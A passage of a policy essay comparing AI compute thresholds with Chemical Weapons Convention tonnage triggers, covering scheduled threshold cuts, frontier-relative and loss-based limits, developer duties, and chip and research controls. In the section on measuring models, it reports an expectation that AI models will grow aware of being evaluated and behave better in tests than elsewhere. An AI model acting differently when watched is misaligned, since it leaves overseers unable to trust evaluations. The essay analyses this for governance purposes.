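| Copying the product | Each tonne needs new ingredients and plant time | Anyone who has the model file can copy it |
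| Physical traces | Residues can last for weeks or years | Buildings, power use and heat are visible, but reveal little about what the chips trained |
| Changing the number | About a year if no state objects | A few months in the EU if nobody objects; new legislation in California |

The gap between the two speeds may be widening. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than over the previous few years. Bigger training runs may explain some of the faster fall, so it isn't a direct measure of algorithmic progress. Still, a regulator who set a schedule using data up to 2025 could already be behind.

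The difference in what the law covers below the threshold may matter even more. If a tonnage trigger becomes too high, the OPCW loses early notice of some plants, but making a weapon there is still a crime. If a compute threshold becomes too high, a developer below it may have no safety duties under that law at all. The EU is partly protected because the Commission can designate a powerful model below the threshold.

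A single missed case matters more for AI because models can be copied. A plant that makes 5 tonnes of a chemical must repeat the work to make another 5, and the Convention requires a government that holds chemical weapons to destroy them under OPCW inspection. After a developer releases a model openly, other people can keep copies and change them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the models already released, and instead propose a ban on retraining them with more than 10²³ operations.

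AI inspectors have one advantage because large data centres are conspicuous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared ones with satellite and infrared images, records from equipment suppliers and checks for hidden rooms. It says these methods would have difficulty finding underwater or well-concealed sites. They also can't identify which model was trained on the chips they locate. A chemist can swab a pipe to identify what flowed through it, but a chip that has finished a training run looks like any other.

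### Lowering the number on a schedule

Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. One would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷. At sixfold annual progress, the computation needed for a given capability would take almost four years to fall from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁴, so the gap between these thresholds is far larger than a safety margin.

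Several proposals include ways to lower the compute threshold over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, because they expect dangerous systems to need less compute over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel guided by broad capability tests. For example, if a new model matched an older one's score with a sixth of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a sixth of its previous level.

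Scher and colleagues propose the fastest way to change a threshold. The head of their proposed technical body could change one immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto.

Five review conferences have left every tonnage trigger unchanged, which suggests that reviews alone don't change thresholds. A better rule would lower the AI threshold automatically unless there is a vote to stop it. If the threshold were cut threefold each year, it would fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years without new negotiation.

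Choosing how fast to lower the compute threshold is difficult because the two main estimates of algorithmic progress are far apart. The law still becomes less effective over time if the threshold falls too slowly, but it starts to cover universities and small companies if the threshold falls too fast. Sixteen chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025 can perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. The OPCW would face a similar problem if it lowered its triggers, because the same inspectors would have more sites to cover.

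Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes raising the training-compute threshold over time so that the rules cover only the most advanced systems. This keeps the workload manageable but gives up oversight of older capabilities just as more people become able to reproduce them.

### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A threshold can also move with the leading models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. This definition doesn't have to be revised as models improve, and it covers a new model that performs well enough, even if training it took little compute.

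But a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify, because that depends on how well the model turns out and on what competitors release. A company could start a run expecting to be a year and a half behind the leaders and finish close to them. Compute, revenue and spending are easier to check in advance, which is probably one reason regulators prefer them.

A relative threshold is also poorly suited to permanent dangers, because it stops covering a model once the leaders are far enough ahead. If a model can help someone attack a power grid in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, even if it is two years behind the leaders. Defences may have improved, but not necessarily everywhere. The Convention keeps sarin on Schedule 1 even when chemists discover something worse.

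*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests getting round this by using several thresholds and applying the rules to any system that passes at least one. One threshold could track general capability, and others could cover specific risks. This is similar to the Convention's separate schedules, though somebody still has to decide which risks deserve their own threshold.

### Measuring the model itself

Regulators could also measure the result of training instead of the compute used, which would bring AI rules closer to the chemical triggers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Under the proposal, developers would share their pretraining loss and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. They wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

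Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because a developer that trains more efficiently reaches the limit with less compute. For this reason, Tenobrus, a commentator at the evaluation organisation METR, thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute", though he was unsure that it was exactly the right measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

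Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would probably fix most of this problem, provided that everyone used the same text. OPCW staff face a simpler version of it when two governments report the same chemical shipment in different units.

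The more troublesome problem with loss is that it is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's o1 and o3 gained most of their advantage over GPT-4o. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

Applying the limits would also require quick decisions. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity, OpenAI's measure of loss, is between about 0.70 and 0.68. On Cotra and Denain's figures, the measure fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. A developer would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about eleven months at the old one.

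Tests of specific skills, such as hacking, measure something closer to what lawmakers fear. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger because testers can't anticipate every way a model could fail. Chemical sampling has a similar weakness, since it can miss a poison that isn't in the inspectors' database. But a chemical sample behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

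The tests also can't be run until a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but they keep a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities in advance. This supports Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter and then running tests.

### Duties on developers

California already applies some duties to developers rather than individual models, but its incident reporting depends on whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company's size or research activity triggered all the duties, they would also cover efficient models trained with less compute.

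Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare a catch-all class of plants because of what their equipment could make. A company with thousands of AI chips and a large research team likewise has the means to build a dangerous model, regardless of what it released last year.

The OPCW learns little about what a plant could do from declarations for the catch-all class, and AI declarations could have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what a more informative AI declaration could contain. The company reports how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It plans to let independent evaluators check the figures. These measures describe a developer even between model releases, but their value depends on whether outsiders have real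 access.

A developer's size can also be a poor guide to what its models can do. A start-up with little revenue could use a better method to match a large competitor, and a government laboratory may have no revenue. Lowering the revenue or spending limits would catch more of these developers but would add paperwork for harmless companies. Developer-based duties look like a good way to close the gap in compute thresholds for companies that regulators already know about, such as Anthropic, but they do much less about somebody who copies a released model or trains one in secret.

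### Limits on hardware

The rules for a country's main Schedule 1 facility are a clear chemical precedent for controls on hardware. They need a ban on continuous operation as well as limits on vessel volume. Similarly, a limit on the number of AI chips has to cover how people connect and use them.

Scher and colleagues' draft does this fairly carefully. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be at a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together over a network. The draft would also limit the cluster's total memory and forbid owners from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

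Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban clusters above a certain speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other at 10²⁰. A cluster running at the lower limit would need just over three years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, while one at the higher limit would need less than four months. A low enough speed limit can therefore give inspectors time to notice a forbidden run.

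*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers slowing the connections between chips, since the chips in a large training run need to exchange a lot of data. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, using inspections and cameras. But better distributed training methods and algorithmic progress would weaken this limit. Reinforcement learning can also use most of its compute to run the model, which needs less communication than updating it.

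Controls on chips are still more likely to work than controls on flow reactors. A competent workshop can make a small reactor, and people can 3D-print one, but only a few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips. Governments can track new chips from the factory, although they would also have to find those already sold.

Any fixed chip limit becomes less effective over time, because the same capability needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so a capability that takes 16 H100s today would take fewer than two after two years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

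### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. Under the draft treaty, all training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need inspectors' approval, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective.

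This debate has sharpened because of the news that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. Commenters in the backslashN thread discussed Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public while monitoring the large clusters that could use them. One of them, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

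The Convention offers little precedent for the ban on efficient training methods that Scher and colleagues want. It bans developing chemical weapons, but it leaves chemists free to improve reactors and catalysts, and even encourages peaceful chemistry. A ban on efficient training methods would restrict much more ordinary research, because the same methods make harmless AI cheaper. It would also be hard to enforce. A better training method may be only a few lines of code, so inspectors would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
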